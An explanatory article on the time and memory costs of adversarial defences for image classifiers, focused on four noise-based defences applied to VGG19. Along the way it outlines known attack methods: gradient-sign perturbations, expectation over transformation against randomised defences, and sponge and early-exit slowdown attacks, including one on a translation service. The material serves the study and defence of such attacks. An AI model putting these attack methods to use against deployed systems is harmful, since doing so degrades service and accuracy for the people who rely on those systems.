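# Constant overhead in adversarial defences: what protecting a deployed network costs in time and memory

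## Adversarial examples, defences and installations

A neural network that classifies images can give a wrong answer after a change too small for a person to notice. An image altered on purpose to cause such an error is an adversarial example, and a method that makes the network harder to fool in this way is an adversarial defence. Researchers mostly judge defences by how many attacks they stop. Anyone who runs the network on a phone or in a car also has to consider how much time and memory a defence uses, because a device with little memory and a deadline for each answer may be unable to run it. *An Empirical Investigation of Randomized Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Potdevin, Nowotka and Ganesh, 2019) includes this concern in its definition of a good defence, which should add "just constant overhead" in running time and space.

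The best-known adversarial example is a picture of a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took an image classifier called GoogLeNet and worked out, for every number in the picture, whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's error. They then moved every number by the same tiny amount, ε, in the harmful direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

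Here x is the image, y its true label, θ the network's weights and J the error that training tries to reduce. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) shows an example in which ε = 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, changed the label from "panda" to "gibbon". A step this small is enough because the changes to the inputs add up. If a unit of the network takes a weighted sum of n inputs, and its weights have average size m, the attack can shift that sum by εmn. The shift grows with n, although no input changes by more than ε. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, n = 150,528.

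Every test of a defence limits how much an attacker may change an image, because an attacker without a limit could replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon. *Evaluating Robust Neural Networks* (Nowotka, 2019), a talk on the same work as the 2019 paper, lists the three usual measures of change. The ℓ0 measure counts the pixels that changed, ℓ2 is the square root of the summed squared changes, and ℓ∞ is the largest change to any one pixel. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, the public leaderboard RobustBench uses an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, which lets each colour value change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under the strongest attack tried so far within such a limit, so a better attack can lower it later.

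### What the attacker knows

Attacks differ mainly in what the attacker knows, and the US standards institute NIST (2025) maintains current definitions. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole system, including its architecture and training data, and can compute gradients through the network, as Goodfellow and his co-authors did. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and learns from its answers to queries; recent methods often need fewer than 1,000 queries. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute network, makes adversarial examples against it, and sends them to the real target. An adaptive attack is one the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence.

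Adaptive attacks have repeatedly overturned published results. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single conference that claimed to withstand white-box attackers. Seven of them worked by making the gradient useless to the attacker, for example through non-differentiable operations or randomness. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. Low overhead is therefore of little value in a defence that has been tested only against attacks designed for an undefended network.

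Against randomised defences the standard adaptive tool is expectation over transformation. A gradient computed under one random draw may point the wrong way under the next, so the attacker samples many draws and follows the average gradient. This works because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients:

∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ f(t(x))]

where t is a random transformation of the input and E the average over its possible draws. *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022) describes the same averaging for networks whose weights or activations are random. The attacker has to know the distribution of the noise but never the particular draw that the target used. The price is extra computation, roughly one more gradient for every draw sampled.

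### Defences that arrive as a patch

Potdevin and Nowotka worked at Kiel University and Ganesh at the University of Waterloo. They treat a defence d as a function, or in practice a program, that takes a classifier h and returns another classifier for the same images and labels. They write the result as h+d. From here on, h is the base classifier and h+d is the defended classifier. The simplest of their defences adds random noise to the image and passes the noisy image to h, without changing h's weights.

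Potdevin and colleagues looked for defences that could be sent to deployed networks over the internet, as software vendors routinely send patches for security flaws. They excluded any method that needs retraining, including some closely related to their own. To retrain, a vendor has to use the training data again and repeat the computation, whereas adding noise to inputs or weights needs only the network that has already shipped. Nowotka describes the setting as models deployed at large scale, often on mobile or embedded devices with limited resources.

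They ask four things of a good defence. Two of them, efficacy and quality, are accuracies. Let S be a list of test images with their true labels, let A be the list of adversarial examples that an attack on h derived from S, and let M count the labels in an output that match the truth. Then

efficacy of d = M((h+d)(A), S) / |A|

quality of d = M((h+d)(S), S) / |S|

Efficacy is the defended classifier's accuracy on adversarial images, and quality is its accuracy on ordinary ones. Robustness means that any single adversarial example fools only a small fraction of the devices running the defended classifier, and efficiency means that the defence adds constant overhead.

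The researchers tested only on the 35,104 of the 50,000 validation images that their base network, VGG19, already labelled correctly. The undefended network therefore starts with a quality of 1 and an efficacy of essentially 0, and a quality of 0.98 means that the defence spoils 2 in every 100 answers that were right before. More seriously, the attacks that produced A targeted h, and the researchers added the defence only afterwards. Efficacy here measures how well a defence undoes damage aimed at the unprotected network, which is easier than surviving an attack aimed at h+d.

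The attacker in the experiment is weaker in this respect than the one Potdevin and colleagues describe. Their attacker can alter the input at any stage, including the physical object in front of the camera, and can read the network's architecture and weights. The attacker cannot tamper with training or outputs and, most importantly, does not know the random seeds, the starting numbers a program uses to generate its noise. Nowotka adds that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works but has no access to the training data. The researchers call this a white-box model, though under NIST's definitions it would be gray-box, meaning that the attacker has partial knowledge.

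Much depends here on keeping the seeds secret. If a defence perturbs the network's weights once and stores the result, an attacker who reads the perturbed weights off a device no longer needs the seed, because they already have everything it determined. For such a defence, the threat model makes sense only if "reading the weights" means reading those of h, as the vendor shipped them, and the copy on each device stays private.

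### Installations

An installation is one copy of the program that runs the classifier, on one device. Potdevin and colleagues, who borrow the word from operating systems, point out that a program may use something from its device, such as a random seed, so two installations of the same defended classifier can give different answers to the same image. A deterministic defence always gives the same output for the same input, so an adversarial example that fools one installation fools them all.

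With a fixed draw, a randomised defence's noise is drawn once, at installation, so each device behaves deterministically but differently from the others. With a fresh draw, new noise is drawn for every input, so a single device may give different answers for the same image, which a patient attacker can exploit. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argue in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* that a randomised defence can leave a system less secure than a deterministic counterpart would, and they advise designers to avoid randomness where they can.

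### How to measure cost

The most common measure counts arithmetic operations. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. *Partitioning for Intrinsic Model Inversion Resistance in Collaborative Inference* (2025) follows the usual convention of counting this as two floating-point operations (FLOPs). The count follows from the network's design and is the same on any machine. For example, a layer that slides ten 5-by-5 filters over a 28-by-28 greyscale image performs 28 × 28 × 25 × 10 = 196,000 multiply-accumulates.

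Users notice time, which has two measures. Latency is how long one pass through the network takes, and throughput is how many inputs the system handles per second. Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021), in *The Efficiency Misnomer*, give the example of a machine that processes a batch of 100 inputs in one second. Its throughput is 100 inputs per second, but its latency is a full second. A defence can affect the two differently. On a chip with idle capacity, running several copies of a network side by side may barely increase latency but still reduce throughput.

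Memory can also be measured in several ways. The stored weights take up four bytes each in the common 32-bit format, whether or not the network is running. Peak memory is the most the device needs at any moment during a pass, including both the weights and the intermediate results. Memory traffic is the number of bytes moved between the memory and the processor, and it can be large even when little is stored.

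Operation counts are the easiest figures to report, but a network that needs fewer operations can take longer to run. Lee, Choi and Park (2026), in *Hidden Costs for Inference with Deep Network on Embedded System Devices*, built three small networks that recognise handwritten digits and timed them on an embedded board. The plainest needed 1,185,800 multiply-accumulates and 3.298 milliseconds per image. Another replaced each ordinary filter layer with two that need less arithmetic, a standard technique for mobile networks. It needed only 125,440 multiply-accumulates, about a ninth as many, but took 6.033 milliseconds, nearly twice as long.

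The likely cause is work that the count leaves out, such as slicing arrays and allocating memory for each additional step. When Lee and colleagues broke down the running time of the filter layers in Xception, a larger network built on the same technique, the convolution arithmetic took only about half of the time on the embedded board but more than nine tenths on a desktop processor. An overhead measured on a workstation may therefore be a poor guide to the overhead on a phone.

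Memory traffic can also reverse a comparison. A processor can do arithmetic only as fast as data reaches it, so data transfer limits the speed of a step that performs few operations per byte. Busemann, Töniges and Atzmueller (2026), in *Memory Bandwidth, Not FLOPs*, redesigned one stage of a network that outlines objects in images. The new stage did 2.57 times the arithmetic but moved less data. It ran 1.74 times faster than the old one on a small edge computer with a slow memory connection, but slower than the old one on a workstation card with 6.6 times the memory bandwidth. At high resolution, the larger models' peak memory exceeded what the edge computer could hold, so those timings used a smaller network.

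Operation counts can understate the overhead of noise-based defences. Adding a fresh random number to every weight takes little arithmetic compared with a filter layer that reuses each weight at hundreds of positions, but the device must also generate all those numbers and pass every weight through memory. Dehghani and colleagues conclude that no single indicator of efficiency is enough. A useful report on a defence should at least give its time and memory overheads separately and name the hardware.

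### Three meanings of "randomised ensemble"

The phrase "randomised ensemble" can refer to three arrangements that need very different amounts of time and memory. In a population of installations, n devices each run one copy of the defended classifier, and the copies differ only in their random draws. In a voting ensemble, m networks on the same device all process every input, and the program combines their outputs, for example by majority vote. A random-choice ensemble stores M networks and picks one at random for each input; researchers often call this a randomized ensemble classifier.

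| Arrangement | Networks stored per device | Networks run per input | Where the variation lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population of n installations | 1 | 1 | between devices |
| Voting ensemble of m networks | m | m | between the copies that vote |
| Random-choice ensemble of M networks | M | 1 | in the pick made for each input |

The table assumes that each installation in the population runs a single network and that the voting ensemble keeps all its members in memory. A program could instead rebuild the members one at a time from their seeds, which uses less storage but takes more time.

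The 2019 paper uses two of these arrangements. It introduces Randomly Perturbed Ensemble Neural Networks (RPENN), a voting ensemble that copies a trained network m times, perturbs the weights of each copy and takes a vote. To measure robustness, Potdevin and colleagues simulated a population of 128 installations, each with its own seed. In one setting m was 7, so the experiment involved 896 perturbed networks, but each device would have to run only seven.

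## What constant overhead means

The 2019 efficiency criterion of Potdevin and colleagues requires constant overhead. In computer science, a constant cost is one that stays below a fixed number while some other quantity grows. Fetching an entry from an array takes constant time, for example, because it takes no longer in an array of a million entries than in an array of ten. The 2019 definition does not specify which quantity grows, or whether the fixed number is an amount to add or a factor to multiply by, so a defence can meet one version of the requirement and fail another.

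### Adding and multiplying

Let T(h) be the time that h needs for one input, and T(h+d) the time that the defended classifier needs. An additive bound limits the extra time to a fixed amount c:

T(h+d) ≤ T(h) + c

A multiplicative bound limits the overhead factor, which is the cost of h+d divided by the cost of h:

T(h+d) ≤ c · T(h)

Whether the bound is additive or multiplicative, a single constant c must hold for every network in some range, such as all the classifiers a vendor ships. The additive bound is stricter for large networks. If every network in the range takes at least time t₀ to run undefended, an additive bound of c keeps the overhead factor to at most 1 + c/t₀. But a bound on the factor doesn't guarantee a bound on the extra time. A defence that runs the network twice always has a factor of 2, and its extra time grows with the network.

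The choice of bound can reverse a comparison between defences. Forough and Haddadi (2025), in *Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense*, timed several defences against membership inference, an attack that tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. The undefended network took 0.1414 milliseconds per input. HAMP, which runs the network a second time on a random input, took 0.2819 milliseconds, or 2.0 times as long. MemGuard, which searches for a small change to the output scores that will mislead the attacker, took 28.1 milliseconds, or 198.8 times as long as the undefended network.

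MemGuard's very poor result by that measure would improve on a slower network, because its search works only on the output scores. The time the search takes depends on the number of classes and search steps, and hardly at all on the network. On a network that took 100 milliseconds, the search would still add about 28 milliseconds, a factor of 1.28, while HAMP would add another 100. MemGuard would add less time than HAMP on any network slower than about 28 milliseconds. As networks grow, MemGuard satisfies an additive bound and HAMP does not, although HAMP was about 100 times faster in the experiment.

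The same two bounds apply to memory, with S(h) for the space that h needs:

S(h+d) ≤ S(h) + c  or  S(h+d) ≤ c · S(h)

A defence's time overhead can differ from its memory overhead. Running a network twice in sequence doubles the time but barely changes peak memory, because the second pass reuses the memory the first released. Storing seven copies of a network takes seven times the memory for weights, even if the chip can run all seven in little more time than it needs for one.

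### Constant in which quantity

Whether an overhead is constant also depends on which quantity varies. The table lists five kinds of extra work and omits minor operations, such as drawing the noise and counting the votes in the last two rows.

| What the defence adds | Extra time per input | Overhead factor as the network grows | What else raises the extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on the input | proportional to the number of input values | falls towards 1 | larger images |
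| Noise on the output scores | proportional to the number of classes | falls towards 1 | more classes |
| One extra pass | T(h) | stays at 2 | nothing |
| Vote among m networks | (m − 1) · T(h) | stays at m | more networks |
| Vote over k noisy copies of the input | (k − 1) · T(h) | stays at k | a stronger guarantee |

Adding noise to the input takes more computation for larger images, so its overhead is not constant in image size under an additive bound. It is roughly constant under a multiplicative bound, because the work of a filter layer also grows in proportion to the number of pixels. Adding noise to the output scores takes even less computation. Forough and Haddadi's own defence, DynaNoise, does this and had an overhead factor of 1.01, though none of their datasets had more than ten classes.

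The number of installations, n, behaves differently from everything in the table. Each device runs only its own copy of the program, so its time and memory don't depend on how many other devices exist. The total time and memory for n devices grow with n, but so do the totals for n undefended devices. The overhead is therefore constant in n under either bound, and n doesn't have to be fixed beforehand.

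The number of networks in a vote is harder to keep constant, because it tends to rise with the protection a user wants. Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and derives a guarantee from the vote, needs more copies for a stronger guarantee. Potdevin and colleagues' ensemble, RPENN, offers no guarantee but shows a similar tendency. They chose an ensemble of 7 networks when they wanted the highest efficacy that kept quality above 0.99, and one of 63, nine times as many, when they let quality fall to 0.98 in exchange for more efficacy.

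### The argument that every defence passes

Potdevin and colleagues conclude that all their defences meet the efficiency criterion. RPENN is the hardest case, and their reasoning, with one unstated step filled in, goes like this:

1. RPENN's overhead grows with the size of the network and with the number of copies, m.
2. The size of a given network is fixed.
3. The vendor can fix m ahead of time.
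4. A cost that depends only on fixed quantities is itself fixed.
5. RPENN therefore adds constant overhead.

They treat noise on the input in the same way. Its cost grows linearly with the input dimension, "which is a constant".

All four premises are true, but none of them depends on anything particular to RPENN. The additive bound holds for any defence that always finishes, once its settings are fixed and it is applied to one network. The images have a fixed size and each colour value has 256 levels, so the number of possible inputs is finite, and so is the number of random seeds. Some combination of input and seed must therefore produce the largest extra time, and that time can serve as the constant c. The bound would hold even for a defence that polled a million perturbed copies of the network or took a week to process each image.

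In the argument for RPENN, the constant c can depend on m. The argument shows only that, for every m, there is a c such that the overhead stays below c, which is true of any function of m. To limit how the overhead grows with m, a bound needs a single c that works for every m.

On this reading, the criterion still excludes overhead that grows while a device is in service. For example, a defence that stored every past query to recognise an attacker who keeps sending similar ones would fail the criterion, because it would need more memory each month. Knowing the overhead in advance also lets an engineer check before shipping whether it fits the time available, though it may still be far too high.

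Potdevin and colleagues seem to have seen the difficulty, because they add that the constant should be "very small". This rules out the million copies, but they do not give a number for "very small". They did not measure efficiency in detail, but from experience they describe the overhead as a small constant and RPENN's running time as tolerable for small to medium ensembles. Their implementation generated the copies one after another, and they recommend avoiding this for large ensembles. They also consider large ensembles clearly less efficient than adding noise to the input.

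On a processor with no idle capacity, a vote among seven full-size copies takes about seven times as long as one pass. If h takes 2 milliseconds, the vote takes about 14, and few people would object when the user can wait 100. But if h takes 30 milliseconds, the vote takes about 210, which is too slow for a camera that delivers a new frame every 33. Calling the overhead "very small" does not distinguish between these cases.

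A usable statement has to name the quantity that varies and its range, a numerical limit for time and another for memory, and the hardware. With invented figures, it might read:

*On this phone, for one image at a time and for every network between 5 and 150 million weights, h+d takes at most 1.10 times as long as h and needs at most 1.05 times the peak memory, whatever the input.*

This claim is better than "constant" mainly because a single measurement could refute it. A similar honest claim about RPENN would be that its time grows roughly in proportion to m and that the vendor has tested it up to a stated m on a stated device.

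### Where the 5% and 10% limits come from

Research on adversarial examples has no agreed limit on overhead, but an older branch of computer security has something close to one. Programs written in C or C++ can write past the end of the memory set aside for a piece of data, and attackers use such errors to take control of a machine. Researchers have proposed dozens of automatic protections, but vendors have adopted few of them. *SoK* (Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, 2013), a survey of these protections, concluded that techniques with an overhead above roughly 10% tend not to gain wide adoption. It adds that some people put the limit for average overhead at 5%.

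| Protection | Average slowdown | Maximum slowdown | In use in 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random placement of libraries in memory | 0% | 0% | yes |
| Secret value that reveals an overwritten return address | 0% | 5% | yes |
| Second copy of all return addresses | 5% | 12% | no |
| Random placement of the whole program, 32-bit machines | 10% | 26% | no |
| Check that each jump goes to a permitted place | 16% | 45% | no |
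| Bounds check on every pointer | 67% | 150% | no |

These figures come from the developers of each tool and from different test programs, so Szekeres and colleagues treat them as rough estimates. Every protection in use had an average slowdown of about zero, and the second copy of return addresses remained unused even though its slowdown was only 5%. Adoption was therefore rare above the 10% level, but staying below it did not guarantee adoption.

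Compatibility was another obstacle. Szekeres and colleagues blame it for the failure of some protections with fairly low overhead, since programs protected this way did not work properly with unmodified libraries. Random placement gives the clearest evidence about the effect of overhead, because the technique stays the same and only the overhead changes. Most Linux distributions randomised the addresses of libraries, which added no overhead, but left the main program at a fixed address to avoid an average slowdown of 10%.

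The 5% figure has a less formal origin in the BlueHat Prize, which Microsoft launched in 2011 with $200,000 for the best new protection against memory errors. The launch slides required low overhead and gave as an example "CPU and memory cost no more than 5%". Low overhead was part of a practicality criterion worth 30% of the score, and Microsoft's *Technical analysis of the top BlueHat Prize submissions* (2012) lists it as one of several questions under that heading. When Microsoft (2015) explained how it judged entries to a successor programme, it declined to set any single percentage. Its reviewers looked at processor time, elapsed time and several kinds of memory use in realistic workloads, and asked whether the security gained justified the overhead.

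There is a good case for applying these limits to neural networks. Potdevin and colleagues compare their notion of robustness to random placement in memory, and a vendor who ships their defences as a patch faces the same problem as the Linux distributions did. Most users will never meet an attacker, but all of them bear the overhead all the time and will notice a slower device, which they have no more reason to tolerate from a neural network than from other software.

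Szekeres and colleagues' percentages refer to whole programs, but a classifier is often only one step in a longer process. If the classifier accounts for a share s of the response time and a defence multiplies its running time by f, the whole response takes 1 + s(f − 1) times as long. For example, doubling the running time of a classifier that takes a tenth of the response time slows the response by only 10%. A percentage is even less useful for real-time systems, which still meet their deadlines if the added time fits into the idle time beforehand and fail if it doesn't.

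People have also accepted increases in computation far above 10% in exchange for better accuracy. Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020), in *A Panda?*, point out that the 56-layer ResNet improved accuracy on ImageNet by 19% over the older AlexNet, with four times the computation per image. The later EfficientNet gained a further 10% with nine times the computation of ResNet. Some users might accept a similar increase for robustness, but the accuracy gains helped with ordinary images, whereas a defence helps only when someone attacks.

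Memory overhead may need a stricter limit now than in 2013, when Szekeres and colleagues considered it much less of a problem than speed for most applications, even though some protections doubled memory use. A large network can run out of memory on a small device, as Busemann and colleagues found on their edge computer, and allowing more time does not solve that.

On balance, 10% of the whole response time is a sensible default limit for a defence that a vendor installs on everyone's device without asking. There is little reason to apply it to a system whose owner knowingly buys protection, such as a face-recognition gate. If either limit were applied to the network's own running time, it would rule out every voting ensemble of full-size copies unless the hardware has idle capacity, because even two copies take about twice as long to run as one. It would still allow defences that add noise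 to the input.

### Costs paid once and costs paid for every input

The 2019 criterion covers the overhead of running a classifier but not of training it. A vendor needs to count both together. If a defence costs A once and b for every input, then N inputs cost A + bN, or A/N + b each. As N grows, A/N shrinks towards zero and the cost per input approaches b.

A defence called SELENA trains 25 partial models and then trains a single network to imitate their combined answers. In Forough and Haddadi's measurements, this training took 2.61 times as long as for the undefended network, but the finished network ran at exactly the original speed. MemGuard trains an auxiliary network, which brought training to 1.66 times the original time, and it then added about 28 milliseconds to every input. If ordinary training takes ten hours, SELENA needs 9.5 hours more training than MemGuard. MemGuard's added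 delays total that much after about 1.2 million inputs, which a popular phone app could process in a day.

The two kinds of overhead also fall on different people. The vendor pays for training in a data centre, while the computation for each input drains the user's battery. A program can sometimes trade one kind for the other. RPENN, as Potdevin and colleagues describe it, draws new weights for each input. Drawing them only once would save that time on every later image, but the program would then have to store all m copies.

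### When the attacker chooses the input

All the figures so far describe a typical input. They are nearly sufficient for an ordinary image classifier, because the network performs the same arithmetic on every image of a given size. Other systems do more computation on some inputs than on others, and their average can be much lower than their maximum. An attacker can look for the inputs that require the most computation.

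Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Sponge Examples*, showed how large the gap can be. They started with a pool of random inputs, measured the energy or time each one took, kept the tenth that took the most, recombined and altered those, and repeated. The method needs no knowledge of the network. Against language models, the resulting inputs often raised time and energy use about 30-fold, although they were no longer than ordinary ones. In a test on Microsoft's translation service, a 50-character text raised the response time from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds.

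Language models are vulnerable because texts of the same length can require different amounts of computation. The program first cuts the text into pieces called tokens. The 16-letter word "Athazagoraphobia" makes four tokens, but with one typing error it makes seven, and a 16-character string of letters and slashes can make 16 tokens. The model then produces its output one token at a time, so an input that leads to a long answer requires even more computation.

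Image classifiers were much less affected. Their input has a fixed size, and the only gap Shumailov and colleagues found came from chips that skip multiplications by zero. Images chosen to produce few zeros raised energy use by 1 to 3% on a simulated chip of this kind. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey by Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), cites a later study that also found an increase of at most about 3% and could not reproduce the original results.

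The gap returns when designers make an image classifier adaptive. An early-exit network has small additional classifiers between its layers and stops at the first one that is confident enough, so easy images need only part of the computation. Hong and colleagues scored such networks by how early they stop, from 0 for a network that never stops early to nearly 1 for one that almost always does. Standard attacks that cause wrong answers did not reliably slow these networks down. One attack made a network based on VGG-16 stop earlier, raising its score from 0.77 to 0.85, because the network reached a wrong answer quickly and confidently.

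Hong and colleagues therefore changed the attacker's objective in their attack, DeepSloth, which pushes the output of every exit towards equal probabilities for all classes so that no exit is confident. Changing each colour value by at most 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1, removed 90 to 100% of the early-exit score. A single perturbation reused on many images removed 5 to 45%. Training the network on adversarial examples, the standard defence against attacks that cause wrong answers, gave only limited protection against this slowdown.

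They also tested a network split between a small device and a remote server, where easy images never leave the device. The abstract reports a slowdown of 1.5 to 5 times, but Gu and colleagues point out that this figure compares the added delay with the roughly 2 milliseconds the attacker spends on each image. Compared with normal operation, average latency under attack rose from 0.5 to about 11 milliseconds (about 22 times) on CIFAR-10, where the system had saved the most time on ordinary images, and from 7.4 to about 11 milliseconds (about 1.5 times) on a harder dataset.

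Suppose a defence quickly checks every image and runs a cleaning step, which takes ten times as much computation as h, only on those that look suspicious. If the check flags 1% of ordinary images, the average overhead factor is 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.1, just inside the 10% limit. An attacker who sends only suspicious images raises it to 11. The defence would have introduced this weakness, which the undefended classifier almost entirely lacked. A vote among seven networks that stops once four agree has a milder version of the same problem, since an image that splits the vote can require up to three more passes than one on which the first four networks agree.

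This matters to Potdevin and colleagues because the attacker in their threat model may target availability as well as correct answers. A limit on average overhead measured with ordinary images does not limit the overhead such an attacker can cause. Gu and colleagues recommend reporting the median, 95th and 99th percentiles of latency, both under attack and in normal use. Even the figures under attack depend on how good the attack was, because most studies find slow inputs without proving that no slower ones exist. A defence that does the same work on every input needs no such search.

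Follow-up work has extended the attacks to more systems. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, by Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022), describes an attack that tampers with training so that the finished network uses more energy on every input. An overhead factor would not reveal this, because it is measured relative to h, which has itself become slower. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) studies spiking networks, which save energy by computing only when a unit fires. According to Gu and colleagues, inputs crafted one at a time raised the number of these operations by 1.5 to 2.6 times and left at least 98% of predictions unchanged, so monitoring only the predictions would reveal little.

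The danger is easy to overstate. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), another survey, notes that an attacker without access to the network may need a prohibitively long search, partly because the target gets slower as the search succeeds. Gu and colleagues also describe a re-evaluation by Monteuuis and colleagues of four attacks that slow down object detectors by filling the image with phantom objects. The attacks did not carry over from one version of a detector to another. A slower component also does not necessarily make the whole system late. In one test of a detector followed by a program that tracks objects between frames, changes to the image within the usual limit of 8/255 made the whole process at most 1.47 times slower, and it missed none of its 33-millisecond deadlines. With changes four times as large, the process became up to 13.54 times slower and missed every deadline.

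Shumailov and colleagues propose measuring ordinary inputs before deployment, setting a cut-off, and returning an error for any input that exceeds it. The cut-off has to limit the computation, not just the output. Gu and colleagues describe a popular detector that applies its maximum number of objects only after the slow step, so lowering that maximum shortens the output but saves no time in that step. A defence with a cut-off also needs a rule for what happens when it runs out of time. If the program falls back on the undefended answer, an attacker can switch the defence off by making it slow. If the program refuses to answer, the attacker has blocked the service for that input, which may be acceptable for a photo app but not for a car. For cars, Shumailov and colleagues advise designing for the worst case from the start.

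## What four noise-based defences cost on a large image classifier

Potdevin and colleagues compared four defences that add random noise to a trained network. L1 adds noise to the image, L+ adds it to the network's weights, and L* adds it to both. RPENN adds noise to the weights of several copies of the network and combines their outputs. L1 and L* come from a 2014 paper by Gu and Rigazio, who tested them on small networks that classify handwritten digits. L+ and RPENN were new in 2019. The names are unrelated to the ℓ0 and ℓ2 measures of how far an attacker changes an image.

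The base classifier was VGG19, which had more weights than any other network in Keras, the software library the researchers used. The PyTorch library lists it with 143,667,240 weights and 19.63 billion multiply-accumulates per image. OpenVINO's *vgg19-caffe2* lists 39.3 billion operations because it counts each multiplication and each addition separately. At four bytes each, the weights take up 575 MB, matching the size of the weight file in Hugging Face's *vgg19.tv_in1k*. Each input image has 150,528 colour values.

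### Noise on the input

To classify an image x, L1 draws one random number for each colour value from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. It adds these numbers to the image and passes the result to h:

x′ⱼ = xⱼ + εⱼ, where εⱼ ~ N(0, σ²)

output = h(x′)

The noise is meant to mask the attacker's pattern while leaving the object recognisable. Potdevin and colleagues chose σ = 2.46 to keep quality above 0.99, and σ = 4.09 for more protection with quality above 0.98. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so these settings typically change a value by 1 to 2% of the full range.

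On VGG19, L1 needs 150,528 Gaussian draws and as many additions, about one of each for every 130,000 multiply-accumulates in the network. A draw takes more work than an addition. *TreeGRNG* (Crols, Paim and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method, Box-Muller, which turns two uniform random numbers into two Gaussian ones using a logarithm, a square root, a sine and a cosine. But even at 100 operations per draw, a generous estimate, L1 would add only 15 million operations to the network's 39.3 billion, or 0.04%. The noise takes up 0.6 MB if the program stores all of it at once, and almost nothing if the program adds each number as it draws it.

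### Noise on the weights

L+ leaves the image alone and adds a random number to every weight:

w′ⱼ = wⱼ + εⱼ, where εⱼ ~ N(0, σ²)

In the version that Potdevin and colleagues describe, the program reads each image, draws new noise for it and then runs the perturbed network. VGG19 needs 143.7 million draws per image, 954 times as many as L1. At 100 operations per draw, that is 14.4 billion operations, or about 37% of the network's own arithmetic.

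Most of the noise goes to layers that do little of the computation. VGG19's last three layers, which are fully connected, hold 86% of the weights but perform only 0.6% of the multiply-accumulates, because they use each weight once per image. The filter layers use each weight about 970 times on average. For most of VGG19's weights, drawing the noise therefore takes far more work than using the weight.

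L+ also triples the memory traffic for weights. An undefended pass reads 575 MB of weights, while L+ reads them, writes 575 MB of perturbed weights and reads those back. On a device that moves 50 GB per second (an assumed figure), the additional 1.15 GB takes 23 milliseconds per image. The program also has to keep the original weights, since the noise would otherwise build up from one image to the next, so the memory for weights doubles to 1.15 GB. Perturbing one layer at a time reduces the extra memory only to 411 MB, the size of the largest layer. Custom layers could avoid the extra traffic by adding the noise during the multiplication, but they would still need all the random draws.

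Engineers who build Bayesian neural networks, which draw their weights at random to estimate how certain an answer is, also face this problem. *VIBNN* (2018), a hardware design for such networks, already treated fast generation of Gaussian numbers as crucial. One of the lightweight methods it considers combines old random numbers to make new ones, but it requires a stored pool and leaves the numbers somewhat correlated. Crols and colleagues report that generators for random weights bring "significant area and energy overheads" on the smallest devices. Their own generator needs about a tenth of the circuit area of the best earlier design and 3.7 times less energy per number, but it is a hardware circuit, so a vendor cannot add it to existing phones through a software update.

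A fixed draw removes all of this overhead, because the program saves the perturbed weights in place of the originals. The network then runs at its original speed and uses no more memory than before, as long as the perturbed weights stay private.

Some evidence suggests that a fixed draw protects as well as a fresh one. In *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*, Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2024) studied an inherently noisy IBM chip that stores weights as electrical conductances. Writing a weight leaves a small permanent error, which amounts to a fixed draw, and every later computation adds a new fluctuation, which amounts to a fresh one. In simulations, the researchers scaled each kind of noise until it lowered ordinary accuracy by 5%, and attacks then succeeded equally often against both.

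This comparison used one gradient-based attack and a network trained with noise, so its results may not apply to L+ on an ordinary network. The researchers also found that noise on a layer's outputs protected better than noise on its weights. If that holds more widely, L+ with fresh draws adds the noise with the highest overhead to the weights, where it protects less.

L* combines the steps of L1 and L+, and its 143.8 million draws add practically the same overhead as those of L+. In the 2019 experiment it also behaved almost exactly like L+. Potdevin and colleagues suggest that this is because L* uses a single σ for the image and the weights, and the weights of VGG19 tolerate very little noise. The chosen σ was 0.000471, which makes the noise on the image about 5,000 times weaker than in L1 and far smaller than one step of colour. The experiment therefore gives little evidence of what useful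 amounts of both kinds of noise would achieve together.

### Voting among perturbed copies

RPENN scales the noise to each weight. It draws the new value from a normal distribution centred on the old one:

w′ⱼ ~ N(wⱼ, (λwⱼ)²)

Here λ is the relative deviation, so with λ = 0.05 each weight typically changes by about 5% of its size. The noise that L+ used would typically change a weight of 0.001 by 47% and a weight of 0.1 by 0.5%. RPENN uses the relative noise to draw m complete sets of weights, runs the image through all m networks, and averages the outputs or takes a majority vote.

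The device must make m passes through the network, but it can either store all m copies or regenerate them one at a time. It can regenerate the same copies for every image from saved seeds, or use new seeds to produce fresh ones. The table covers both storage and regeneration for the two ensemble sizes Potdevin and colleagues selected.

| Defence on VGG19 | Gaussian draws per image | Multiply-accumulates per image | Memory for weights |
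|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 19.6 billion | 575 MB |
| L1 | 150,528 | 19.6 billion | 575 MB |
| L+, fixed draw | 0 | 19.6 billion | 575 MB |
| L+ or L*, fresh draw | about 144 million | 19.6 billion | 1.15 GB |
| RPENN, m = 7, stored | 0 | 137 billion | 4.0 GB |
| RPENN, m = 7, regenerated | 1.0 billion | 137 billion | 1.15 GB |
| RPENN, m = 63, stored | 0 | 1,237 billion | 36.2 GB |
| RPENN, m = 63, regenerated | 9.1 billion | 1,237 billion | 1.15 GB |

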